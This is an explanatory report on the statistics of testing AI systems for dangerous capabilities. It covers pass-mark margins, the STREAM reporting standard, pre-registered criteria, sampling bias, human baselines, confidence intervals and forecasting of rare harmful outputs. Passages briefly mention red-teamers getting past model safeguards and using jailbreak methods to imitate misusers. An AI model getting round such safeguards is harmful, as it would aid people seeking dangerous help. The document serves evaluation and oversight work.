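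An easy test is no longer useful for ruling out dangerous capabilities once the best models pass it. When Reed and colleagues added human scores to Google DeepMind's results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model was ahead of experts on three of the six biology and chemistry tests and plausibly level with them on the other three, though the experts had taken a harder version of one test. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that current tests are generally not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability, and lists Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as developers that have been unable to do so for some of their models. Ho and Berg's view that a low benchmark score is reassuring still holds, but leading models seldom get low scores any more.

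### Why a pass mark needs a margin

In the 60% example, suppose the test has 100 questions drawn at random from a large pool, and the model would answer 65% of the whole pool correctly. It should fail the rule-out test, but about one time in eight it will score below 60% because of which questions happened to be drawn. A model whose true rate is exactly 60% will score below that threshold 46% of the time.

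Testers can allow for this by setting the pass mark lower than the level they care about. The last column below gives the highest whole-number mark at which a model with a true rate of 60% has at most a 5% chance of being wrongly cleared.

| Questions | Chance that a 65% model scores below 60% | Rule-out mark with a margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 19% | below 48% |
| 100 | 12.5% | below 52% |
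| 400 | 2% | below 56% |
| 1,000 | less than 0.1% | below 57% |

Because of the margin, testers will have to investigate some models that are weaker than the novices. With 100 questions and a mark of 52%, one with a true rate of 55% will score at or above the mark about three-quarters of the time. Using more questions makes this less common. The extra work seems worthwhile when the potential harm is catastrophic.

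The human score is also uncertain. In another invented example from McCaslin and colleagues, 15 experts average 62% on a test, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true averages compatible with the data) from about 52% to 72%. A model that scores 58% is below these experts' average, but it may match or beat the average of a larger group. Testers who plan to use a human baseline should therefore say in advance whether they will compare the model with the average or with the lower end of the range.

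Some developers' criteria may include a margin without a number. METR's *pre frontier safety framework*, a template for companies whose models are behind the leading ones, treats a model as safe to release if it meets several conditions, including scoring "substantially lower" than human experts and the leading models of early 2024 on cheap benchmarks. This is better than requiring only a lower score, but two people could still disagree about whether a gap of eight points is substantial, and a criterion is supposed to prevent such disagreements.

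### The STREAM standard

STREAM stands for A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports. In a model report, or system card, a developer describes its safety tests of a new model. STREAM's eight authors include people from METR, SecureBio, GovAI and Stanford University. They started from a checklist by one of them, Luca Righetti, and revised it after comments from 23 experts in government, universities, nonprofits and AI companies. The first version has 28 criteria in six groups and covers only chemistry and biology benchmarks.

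| Group | Criteria | What a model report should contain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threat relevance | 3 | The threat model, any rule-in or rule-out scores, and a sample question |
| Test construction and scoring | 9 | The number and type of questions, who wrote the answer key, and how graders worked |
| Elicitation | 3 | The version of the model, its active safeguards, and the efforts to draw out its ability |
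| Model performance | 3 | Scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | Who the human participants were, how they scored and under what conditions, or why there were none |
| Interpretation of results | 5 | Conclusions, what would have changed them, forecasts, time for review, and disagreements |

A report gets half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum requirement and a whole point for meeting its fuller one. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies all 28 criteria. Developers can leave out hazardous details without losing points if they show those details to an independent body and include that body's statement in the report.

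The criterion closest to pre-registration concerns falsification conditions, the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion. A developer that concludes its model is below a danger threshold must state which combination of results would have put the model above it. For full credit, it must also state whether it registered this interpretation beforehand, publicly or with a credible third party.

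In the example that McCaslin and colleagues supply, the developer gives the British and American testing institutes a list of five warning signs before it runs any tests. It will raise the model's risk level if at least three of them appear:

- The model beats the average human expert on two or more benchmarks.
- It improves novices' success by at least 30 percentage points.
- Red-teamers get past its safeguards in at least 40% of attempts.
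- Internal testers find a major increase in threat in at least four scenarios.
- More than half of an expert panel thinks the model needs stronger protection.

A rule like this is easy to check, and outsiders can see its faults before a decision depends on it. One fault is that a model could raise novices' success by 80 points and still stay at the lower risk level if only one other sign appeared. Mowshowitz in effect asked for such a rule when he questioned Anthropic's biological threshold.

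STREAM measures how well a developer reports its tests, so a bad test can score well if it is well reported. Read literally, the falsification criterion gives full credit to a developer that states its conditions and admits that it registered nothing. This is sensible for a reporting standard because it rewards candour, but a high STREAM score does not guarantee that anyone fixed the criteria in advance.

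### How real model reports scored

Reed and colleagues, all three of whom had worked on STREAM, applied it to three model reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's for o3, Anthropic's for Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports because the reports were among the most detailed available. All three reports came out before STREAM, so the companies could not have written them to fit it.

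Of the 23 criteria in their summary, 16 were met at least partly by at least one report, and eight of those were met fully. No report met the other seven even partly, and these included sample questions, full details of elicitation and falsification conditions. Individual tests met fewer criteria. The best-documented test in the Claude report met 11 of 23 applicable criteria at least partly, and the best-documented test in the Gemini report met 5 of 19.

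OpenAI had internal "indicative thresholds" to signal that a model may have reached a dangerous level, but had not published them. Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark without explaining how the results would combine into a decision. A reader could see that a model had crossed one threshold but not another, but not what Anthropic would have decided if it had crossed both.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a much wider survey, suggests that poor documentation is common throughout AI testing. It collected published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks of all kinds. Half of the benchmarks had documentation for less than about 11% of the items in its reporting scheme. The paper's wider framework includes pre-registration of a test's design, but its tool leaves commitments made before a test to separate registries, because they seldom appear in the published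 documents the tool uses. So even a complete card may not show whether the testers chose their criterion before or after they saw the score.

### Criteria that moved

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes a staff survey whose analysis changed after the answers came in. Anthropic used the survey in its February 2026 risk report to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research. The model had already reached the top of most of the relevant tests, so the argument rested mainly on the opinions of 16 employees.

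The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Five of the 16 employees gave answers that implied more risk than the lowest option. Anthropic then contacted those five, but not the others, to ask what they had meant. It reported that the five had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It also reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. However, one of the five never directly answered the question.

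METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, and classed the selective follow-up as a minor issue. It was more troubled that the lowest option on the form was a chance below 50%, because even 16 such answers couldn't establish that the chance was very low. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because it had other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use in which nobody had credibly reported such automation. It expected Anthropic to correct the statement about the employee who hadn't answered.

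A plan written beforehand would have helped here. In it, Anthropic could have committed to questioning either everyone or no one a second time, and specified how many worrying answers would count as a warning.

Anthropic has also changed how it uses thresholds. Until early 2026, its policy required it to decide whether each model needed the protections of a particular "AI Safety Level", and it called some tests rule-in or rule-out tests for that decision. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 against the thresholds for two such levels. A new policy in February 2026 kept capability thresholds but put more weight on an overall assessment of risk. In its April report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it would now put less emphasis on rule-in and rule-out results. It also acknowledged that the model had reached the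 top of many of its most objective tests, which left the company with noisy trends and the impressions of its own staff.

The new approach may better reflect how little any single test can establish. But impressions leave more room for wishful thinking than scores do, so they need advance commitments at least as much. Not all revisions favour the developer. Anthropic reworded one of its thresholds for AI autonomy, and says the new wording would cover several earlier models.

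An older promise, which Anthropic made in 2023, disappeared less visibly. The company had undertaken to define its fourth safety level by the time it had a model at the third. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 at the third level in May 2025 without a public definition of the fourth. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. By then the policy did include capability thresholds for the fourth level, which are the part a tester needs, and Anthropic had tested the model against them. Outsiders could argue about this only because Anthropic keeps its old policies online. According to the article, though, the change appeared in a marked-up comparison of the two texts but wasn't flagged in the main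 version history.

SecureBio, an outside evaluator, published its working practices in July 2026. It keeps control of its analysis, doesn't let developers remove unfavourable findings, publishes corrections, and holds back some questions to check whether models have seen the rest. These practices limit developers' influence on its results, but they don't include a promise to set criteria before testing, which would prevent the results from influencing SecureBio's choice of criteria.

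### Whether models change too fast for fixed criteria

The main objection to setting criteria in advance is that AI models change quickly. A clinical trial may test the same drug for years, while an AI developer may release several models in one year. By the time testers have agreed on a criterion, the next model may pass the test easily or work with tools that nobody had considered. Models also turn out to have abilities that no one thought to test, so a developer that stuck to its registered plan might ignore the most important thing it learned.

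Reed and colleagues think developers can have good reasons to weigh all the evidence together instead of applying a rigid rule, and that such judgements are harder to register in advance. But they still recommend publishing an indicative set of results that would signal a substantial rise in risk, which the developer could revise as it learned more. McCaslin and colleagues also let developers change their interpretation after registration, if they acknowledge the change.

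Testers can still run unplanned analyses, as long as they label them. Readers need the label because an unplanned finding may be the one striking result from dozens of comparisons. Testers can check such a finding by repeating the comparison on new questions or new people. If there is no real effect, a given comparison has a 5% chance of reaching the usual significance level in one test, but only a 0.25% chance of reaching it in two independent tests.

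If testers unexpectedly find signs that a model can help with a dangerous step, the developer should act on them at once and repeat the test afterwards, because a short delay to deployment does little harm. An unplanned analysis that clears a model deserves more suspicion, since the developer had a reason to look for that result.

Testers can register several score bands in advance, each with its own consequence, instead of a single pass mark. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends tests that capture gradual improvement, for example by dividing a long task into milestones. A criterion can also apply to a whole family of models, so testers don't have to write a new one for every release.

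Fast releases are a reason to decide early what result will count. McCaslin and colleagues note that safety teams have sometimes had only hours or days to review results before a launch. They then have little time to debate what a score means and strong reasons to find it acceptable.

Pre-registration doesn't fix a bad criterion. A developer could register a threshold that no model would ever reach, and Anthropic's apparent 125% threshold for Claude Opus 4 suggests that this can happen by accident. If the developer publishes the threshold before testing begins, someone outside the company could notice the problem in time for the developer to change it.

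## Choosing the people, tasks and conditions to test

Testers who have chosen a good criterion can still get a misleading result by trying the system on the wrong people or tasks. They need to start with the target population, which is the people, tasks and conditions they want their conclusion to cover. For a police camera at a railway station, that means everyone who will walk past it, in the evening rush as well as on a bright, quiet morning.

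Nobody can test all of that, so testers pick from a sampling frame, the list or source of people they can reach. The station's frame might be its season-ticket holders. In a simple random sample, everyone in the frame has the same chance of selection. In a stratified sample, the testers divide the frame into groups, such as age bands, and draw at random within each group to get enough people from the small ones. A convenience sample consists of whoever is easy to get, such as colleagues, students or people who answer an advertisement. Random selection can't make up for a poor frame, so the police will learn little about tourists if they sample only season-ticket holders, however carefully they do it.

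Suppose a system works for 95% of people under 60 and 75% of older people. If 90% of the volunteers in a trial are under 60, the overall success rate will be 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 75% = 93%. If only half of the eventual users are under 60, the success rate in use will be 85%. The failure rate more than doubles, from 7% to 15%, although the system is the same.

Testers who know the mix of users can correct for this by weighting each group's result by its share of the users. But with 100 volunteers, the 75% would be based on ten older people. A stratified sample with 50 people from each group would give a much more precise figure. Weighting also assumes that older volunteers resemble older users. People who volunteer to try new technology are probably more comfortable with it than others their age, and weighting by age won't correct for that.

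### How much a biased sample is worth

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for the error of a sample average, whether or not the sample is random:

sample average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population in the sample, and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome, a measure of how much people's outcomes differ. For a yes/no outcome with half the population succeeding, σ is 0.5. The term ρ is the correlation between taking part and the outcome, and it is positive if people who would succeed are more likely to take part.

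The formula follows from algebra alone. For each person in the population, R is 1 if they take part and 0 if they don't, and G is their outcome. The sample average is the population average of R × G, divided by f. Subtracting the population average of G leaves the covariance of R and G, divided by f. That covariance is the correlation of R and G times their standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)), so dividing by f gives the result above.

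If 10,000 people volunteer from a population of a million and the correlation is 0.005, the share f is 0.01 and the middle term is √99, or 9.95. With a true success rate of 50%, the error is 0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5, or about 2.5 percentage points, which is also the typical error of a random sample of 400 people. Meng's formula for the equivalent random sample size, f/(1 − f) divided by ρ², gives 404.

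| Correlation | Success rate among the volunteers (true rate 50%) | Random sample of equal worth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 50.5% | 10,000 |
| 0.005 | 52.5% | 404 |
| 0.01 | 55.0% | 101 |
| 0.05 | 74.9% | 4 |

The first row shows about the correlation that chance alone produces in a random sample from a million people. A slight difference in volunteering rates, such as 1.05% among people who would succeed and 0.95% among those who would fail, is enough to produce a correlation of 0.005.

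The usual margin of error for 10,000 people is about one point either way, so the testers in this example would report 52.5%, plus or minus one, a range that excludes the true figure. Recruiting more people in the same way would mostly make the testers more confident in a wrong number, which Meng calls the Big Data Paradox. He estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between answering a large 2016 election survey and supporting Donald Trump. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible American voters, would be about as accurate as answers from 400 randomly chosen voters. The 10,000 volunteers are also equivalent to a random sample of about 400, because both samples cover 1% of their population.

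In a small trial, it is easier to think about how likely different people are to volunteer than about the correlation between volunteering and success, which must be tiny when almost nobody takes part. If people who would succeed are twice as likely to volunteer as people who would fail, a true success rate of 50% will look like 67% on average, whether the trial has 30 participants or 300.

Testers can't work out the correlation from their own data, because the data include only people who took part. They need the true answer from another source, which they seldom have. Covid vaccination was an exception, since the US government counted the doses. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared those counts with three surveys meant to represent American adults. The largest recruited people through Facebook and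 got about 250,000 responses a week. In May 2021 its estimate of vaccination was 17 points too high. A survey by Axios and Ipsos got only about 1,000 responses at a time, but it recruited its panel by postal address and gave tablets and internet access to members who had neither. Its estimate was about 4 points too high. Bradley and colleagues calculated that a week of Facebook responses in April was about as accurate as a random sample of fewer than ten people.

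The Census Bureau weighted the answers to the third survey by race and education, but the result was still off by 14 points, so the people it reached must have differed from the rest in other ways too. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* describes the same pattern in India, where errors averaged 37% in a survey of about 25,000 people and 14% in one of about 2,700.

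*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to the American analysis, objects that Meng's framework can't settle whether a survey is good enough for following trends and leaves out errors other than sampling bias. Bradley and colleagues found that the errors of the two big surveys grew from a few percentage points in January to 14 or more in May, so those surveys were unreliable for trends too. Errors other than sampling bias also matter in AI trials. If graders mark answers wrongly, or people in the control group secretly use a chatbot, the result will be wrong even with a perfect sample.

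### Benchmark questions are a sample too

A model's score on a benchmark depends on which questions the benchmark's makers picked from the many they could have used. *Measuring what Matters*, a review of 445 language model benchmarks, gives the example of mathematics questions from an exam that bans calculators. The examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score on the exam won't predict how it does with larger numbers, which language models handle less well.

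The makers of 12.3% of the benchmarks relied entirely on convenience samples, meaning data that was already available. The paper is inconsistent about how many used them at all. In one passage, "another 27.0%" used them in part, which would make 39.3% in total, but a later passage gives 27.0% as the total. Only 17.1% used any random sampling. More than half used some targeted sampling, in which the makers map out the range of tasks and choose items from across it.

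These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers read each of 46 papers and agreed only moderately on how to classify them. The review covers papers from academic conferences, so it may miss benchmarks that AI companies release themselves, including some tests of dangerous capabilities.

Makers of dangerous capability benchmarks can't sample problems at random because nobody has a list of all the problems an attacker might run into. Virologists wrote the Virology Capabilities Test from problems they remembered. Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery benchmark consists of software flaws that people had already found, which are probably easier to find than the flaws everyone has missed. Both are reasonable places to start, but neither measures the success rate on the problems a real attacker would have.

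A practical alternative is to stratify by the threat model, which means listing the techniques an attacker would need, writing questions on each and reporting the scores separately. Suppose a test has 80 questions on a common technique and 20 on a rarer one, and a model gets 90% of the first group right and 40% of the second. Its overall score is 80%. If the two techniques matter equally, weighting them equally gives a fairer average of 65%. If an attacker needs both, the relevant score is the 40%, because the attack would most likely fail at the rarer technique.

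A smaller test built this way can be more informative than a larger one built from whatever was available, and it costs less to run.

### Whom to compare the model with

About a third of the 445 benchmark papers compared models with people. Such comparison groups can include almost anyone. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a test of language models' cognitive abilities, recruited 12 high-school students, 12 PhD students and 12 IT engineers. Participants had up to about five hours, and those whose answers passed quality checks were paid $70 each, or about $14 an hour if they used all the time.

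*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) used a much bigger group of 420 people, from a pool that the recruitment site Prolific had already screened for work on AI. Participants could use AI tools as long as they didn't rely on them exclusively. That may suit a study of how people and AI work together, but the scores can't serve as a baseline for what people do unaided.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a more principled baseline: a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, working with the same instructions and tools as the AI system. This suits comparisons with people in general, but it would be nearly useless for a virology test, on which most adults could only guess. Testers would instead have to find enough virologists.

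In the STREAM reporting standard, McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how the testers recruited them, and to disclose anything likely to bias the sample, such as drawing every expert from one research group. They point out that "expert" could include people whose expertise has little to do with the threat. In their invented example, the developer discloses that 13 of the 15 experts work in the United States and that few have direct experience of weapons development.

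The standard also covers how much time and help people had and what motivated them to try hard. The hypothetical experts get $200 an hour plus a bonus for high scores. A bored or rushed group will score badly, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is. The opposite mistake is to recruit a few outstanding specialists and conclude that a model is safe because it can't match them.

People and models often take slightly different tests as well. On the Virology Capabilities Test, only the virologists had questions matched to their specialities, so the results, if anything, understate the models' lead.

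### Average users and capable misusers

A sample can be representative in two quite different senses, and a sample that is good in one can be useless in the other.

Police who use facial recognition want to know how often it will make mistakes with the public as a whole and with each group within it. The overall rate can hide a much higher rate in a small group. If a system wrongly flags 10 in 10,000 people from a group that makes up 5% of the public, and 1 in 10,000 other people, the overall rate is only 1.45 in 10,000. A random sample of 2,000 people would include about 100 from that group, too few to measure its rate reliably. Testers should therefore make the group more than 5% of the sample, then weight the results to get the overall rate.

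Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher (2025), in *Why We Shouldn't Trust Facial Recognition's Glowing Test Scores*, found a gap of this kind in the evidence that London's Metropolitan Police relies on. The main British test included too few 12- to 18-year-olds and nobody under 12, although police use facial recognition in places where children walk past. The police therefore have no figure for how well the system works on children under 12, and only a weak one for teenagers. This doesn't establish that the system does worse with children.

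Evaluators also need to sample conditions. The best face recognition algorithms reach 99.95% accuracy in standard American tests, where most of the images are police mugshots and 14% are webcam pictures from service desks. Canmetin and colleagues argue that neither kind of picture resembles a face in a moving crowd, in the rain or behind sunglasses. A police force could record footage at several sites, in different weather and at different times of day, and report the results for each condition.

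The average user hardly matters in a dangerous capability test. If a model lets one person in 1,000 do something catastrophic, it is dangerous even if the other 999 fail. A random sample of 50 people has only a 5% chance of including such a person, and a sample of 500 has a 39% chance. Meng's formula doesn't help here because it concerns averages. He notes that measuring a sample's quality when the target is the population's maximum is still an open problem.

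Testers have to choose participants deliberately. The ideal participant would be the most capable plausible misuser, though testers can't recruit such a person. Plausibility matters because the most capable misuser might be a government weapons programme, which has little need of a chatbot. The threat model should identify someone who has the motive, lacks some of the skill and could get it from the model.

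### Stand-ins for the misuser

Students are the easiest participants to recruit. Romero-Severson and colleagues expect that most laboratory uplift trials will use them, and that they will tend to be motivated and already familiar with AI. Recruiting more people doesn't make an unrepresentative sample representative. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of experiments on how people use AI advice, found that the experiments averaged about 309 participants, but that relying on lay people and online crowd-workers limited what the studies could show about the systems' real users.

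For their study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, wanted people with only a little relevant training. Participants in the chemical, biological and radiological parts needed at least one college-level course in a related subject but could not have completed a degree in it. Participants in the nuclear part didn't need any courses and could have taken at most two.

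The researchers invited more than 7,000 people through professors, university mailing lists and social media. More than 2,000 registered, and checks on their backgrounds left 527 usable participants. This is a large trial for the field, but it still relied on a convenience sample of people whom academics and social media could reach. Fewer than one in 13 of those invited were included in the results.

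The researchers also tried to give each group a similar mix of experience with language models. Balancing the groups, like assigning people to them at random, makes the comparison between groups fair, but it doesn't make the participants resemble the people in the threat model. A well-run trial can accurately measure how much a model helps American undergraduates without showing how much it would help anyone else.

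Gupta and colleagues give two reasons for leaving out more skilled people. The first is that experts could plan an attack without the model, so including them would inflate its apparent effect. This seems wrong for a comparison with a control group, since the experts in that group would also do well and the difference would more likely shrink. The worry is fair for one of the study's other measures, which rates plans made with the model's help without comparing them to the control group's. The second reason is that companies' safety policies mostly cover whether a model creates new threats, not whether it helps people who were already dangerous. This is a reasonable account of the policies, but leaving out more skilled people also excludes the biology graduate who could almost manage alone, the kind of attacker SecureBio expects to see first.

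Testers can get closer to that person by recruiting graduates or working scientists and giving them plenty of time, good tools and practice with the model. They can also work without participants, using their own skill to get the most out of the model. McCaslin and colleagues recommend imitating capable misusers by using the best available methods for getting around safeguards.

They also suggest reporting a model's highest score alongside its average, because a single dangerous answer may be enough to cause harm. The same reasoning applies to people in a trial, but a bigger trial will tend to produce a higher best score, making the same model look more dangerous. If scores follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, the best of 10 people will score about 65 and the best of 100 about 75. The best scores with and without AI are therefore comparable only if the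 groups are the same size.

How far a result transfers depends on whether the stand-in is more or less capable than the misuser.

| Stand-in | If the stand-in succeeds with the model | If the stand-in fails with the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Less capable than the misuser | The misuser could probably succeed too | The misuser might still succeed |
| More capable than the misuser | The misuser might still fail | The misuser would probably fail too |

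When a test measures whether people can complete a task, the two useful results are a success by a low-skilled participant, which suggests that more skilled people would also succeed, and a failure by a highly skilled one, which suggests that less skilled people would also fail. The same reasoning doesn't apply to uplift, which is how much the model improves a person's performance. An expert may gain nothing from a model because the task was already easy for them, while a novice gains a great deal from it.

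It can also be hard to say whether a test participant is more capable than a real attacker. A virologist in a one-day trial has more skill than most people who might misuse a model, but far less time. Most trials also test people one at a time, whereas an attacker might have accomplices. Gupta and colleagues gave participants six hours for a first plan, and reminded the experts who rated the plans that a real attacker might have weeks or months. Nobody carried out the plans, so the ratings are expert guesses about what would have worked. A low rating might reflect a bad plan, too little time to write a good one, or a model that didn't help.

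## How much a small trial can show

A small trial gives an uncertain answer even when testers choose the right people and tasks, because another group of similar people would have produced a somewhat different result. A confidence interval describes this uncertainty. If researchers repeated a trial many times and calculated a 95% confidence interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. When 6 of 10 people complete a task, the 95% interval for the true success rate runs from about 31% to 83%, and when 60 of 100 do, it runs from about 50% to 69%. Halving the width takes roughly four times as many people. The interval accounts only for chance differences between groups, not for a biased sample or mistakes in grading.

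### Error bars on benchmark scores

Benchmark scores need confidence intervals too, because the questions are a sample of those the makers could have asked. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) set out a standard method at a time when developers seldom reported intervals. If a model answers a share s of n questions correctly, the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/n), and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of s.

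Miller also described two ways to get a more precise answer without adding questions. Testers can ask each question several times, which reduces the noise from randomness in the model's answers, but not the noise from the choice of questions. In an example with questions of evenly spread difficulty, collecting four answers per question instead of one halves the variance (the square of the standard error), and collecting more can never cut it by more than two-thirds. Testers comparing two models can also take the difference on each question instead of comparing the overall scores. The same questions tend to be hard for different models, so much of the noise cancels out.

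The standard formula works badly on small benchmarks. A model that gets all 20 questions right has an estimated standard error of zero, as if its score were certain. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of tests with known true scores and found that with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. They advise against the formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, which include many of the hardest and most specialised ones. They recommend either the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian calculation. For 20 correct answers out of 20, both give a range from about 84% to nearly 100%.

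### Trials in which nothing goes wrong

Safety testers often get a result of zero. The camera raises no false alerts, or the model gives no dangerous answers. Suppose each trial has the same probability p of going wrong, independently of the others. The chance that n trials all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a system completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For more than about 30 trials, this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After eight trials without a failure, the bound is 31%, so the system could still fail almost one time in three. The bound falls to 3% after 100 such trials and 1% after 300.

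Drug researchers call this the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance uses it to assign a frequency to side effects that appear only after a drug is on sale. The article notes that this can make a side effect look more common than it is, because the rule gives the highest plausible rate rather than the most likely one.

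The bound also assumes that testers would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* therefore advises readers of a trial with no reported harms to ask how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for harms. The equivalent question in AI testing is whether the grader, often another language model, can recognise a dangerous answer.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. A model that refuses all of them could still comply with up to 0.57% of such requests, or one in 174. Kaur recommends that developers publish this figure instead of just reporting that they saw no harmful outputs. A clean result is strong evidence against a high failure rate, because a model that complied 1% of the time would have only a 0.5% chance of refusing all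 520 requests. It is weak evidence against a failure rate of 0.1%, since a model with that rate would have a 59% chance of refusing them all.

Even a tight bound applies only to requests like the ones in the test. An attacker will look for the requests that work.

### Statistical power

Statistical power is the chance that a trial detects a real effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%. Suppose 10% of people can complete a task with the internet alone and 20% can with a model's help. A trial needs about 200 people in each group to detect that doubling with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level. The table shows what smaller trials of the same model would find.

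| People in each group | Power | Average measured rise in the trials that find a significant one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 14% | 27 points |
| 50 | 30% | 18 points |
| 100 | 51% | 14 points |
| 200 | 80% | 11 points |

The true rise is 10 points in every row. Small trials that find a significant effect overestimate it, because only an overestimate is large enough to be significant. With 50 people in each group, the measured rise usually has to reach about 14 points to be significant, so a trial that correctly measured a rise of 10 points would report no significant effect. If journals and newspapers cover only the significant results, their readers will think the model helps nearly twice as much as it does.

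*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns AI researchers about both problems. It says that a trial with 30 people in each group has less than 20% power to detect a moderate effect, which it defines as 0.4 standard deviations. That figure seems too low, since the usual two-sided test has about 33% power, but even at 33% the trial would miss the effect two times out of three. The paper also says that inconsistent grading reduces power further, so a trial whose graders often disagree needs more participants.

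Comparing two safe models takes even more prompts, because failures are rare in both. Kaur calculates that testers need about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the rate of harmful responses from 1% to 0.5%. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is 23%.

A trial that finds no significant difference may have missed a real one, though people often report that there was no difference. Suppose 5 of 50 people succeed without AI and 10 of 50 succeed with it. The 10-point difference isn't significant, and its 95% interval runs from about −4 to +24 points. The trial is consistent with a model that gives no help and with one that more than triples the success rate. If the testers had registered a 15-point rise as their threshold for concern, they couldn't say whether the model had reached it. One large laboratory trial of AI help in biology, covered later, was also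 underpowered.

To show that a model gives little help, testers should decide in advance what rise in the success rate would be too small to matter, then check that the whole confidence interval for the rise lies below it. This can take more people than detecting an effect. If 10% of people succeed with or without the model, a trial needs about 570 people in each group for an 80% chance of ruling out a rise of 5 percentage points.

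### Repeated measurements of the same people

Researchers can collect more data cheaply by testing each person several times, but the extra measurements are worth less than new people. Imagine that 400 volunteers walk past a facial recognition camera ten times each. That makes 4,000 passes, but someone whose face the system finds difficult will probably cause trouble on most of their ten. Statisticians measure this similarity with a within-person correlation, ρ. It is 0 if one person's passes are no more alike than different people's, and 1 if each person gets the same result every time. With m passes per person, the number of independent observations that the data are worth is:

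effective sample size = total passes ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, and the 4,000 passes give about as much information as 730 independent ones. If the system recognises people on 90% of passes, the margin of error is about 2.2 percentage points. An analyst who treated all 4,000 passes as independent would report a margin of 0.9 points.

More passes would hardly help. With this correlation, the effective sample size can't exceed 800 however many times the volunteers walk past, because each person counts as at most 1/ρ, or two, independent observations. The researchers would learn about as much from 730 people who each walked past once.

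Benchmarks have the same problem when several questions share a source. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. When Miller accounted for this grouping in results from Anthropic models, the standard error tripled, so the test was only about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions.

Kaur gives a case from Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an older model. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that the model gave a worse response than a fixed refusal in four cases. Four prompts out of 328 is 1.2%, with an interval from 0.3% to 3.1%. The rate per response would better describe what users receive, but readers can't calculate it because Anthropic didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were worse than the refusal.

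Red-teaming can provide even less evidence than the number of attempts suggests. Kaur argues that an expert who makes a hundred attempts, adjusting each based on the last, has run one trial. To run a second, someone would have to start from scratch.

### Rare behaviour at scale

A behaviour that occurs on average once in 10,000 trials has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a test of 1,000 trials. In a million uses, it will happen about 100 times. Testers would need about 30,000 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

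Near-perfect scores are hard to interpret. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu et al., 2026) compares systems that are right 99.9% of the time with systems that are right 99.999% of the time. The less reliable system makes 100 times as many errors, yet it has a 37% chance of a perfect score on a 1,000-question test.

A model that refuses a request once may comply if someone sends the same request thousands of times. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore estimated the probability that a model would respond harmfully to each query in a test, even if it had never done so. They then used the highest probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest probability among the queries in a much larger deployment.

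To do this, they convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as floods, suggests that the highest scores should rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

To illustrate what the line implies with invented numbers, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the tenth-riskiest query has a 10⁻⁸ probability of producing the behaviour and the riskiest has a 10⁻⁴ probability. These are roughly the worst query in 100 and the worst in 1,000, so a tenfold increase in queries has halved the exponent. If the pattern continues, the worst query in 10,000 will have a probability of 10⁻², and the worst in 100,000 will have a probability of 10⁻¹. Evaluators could therefore use a test in which the model never misbehaved to predict that some query would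 produce the behaviour one time in ten.

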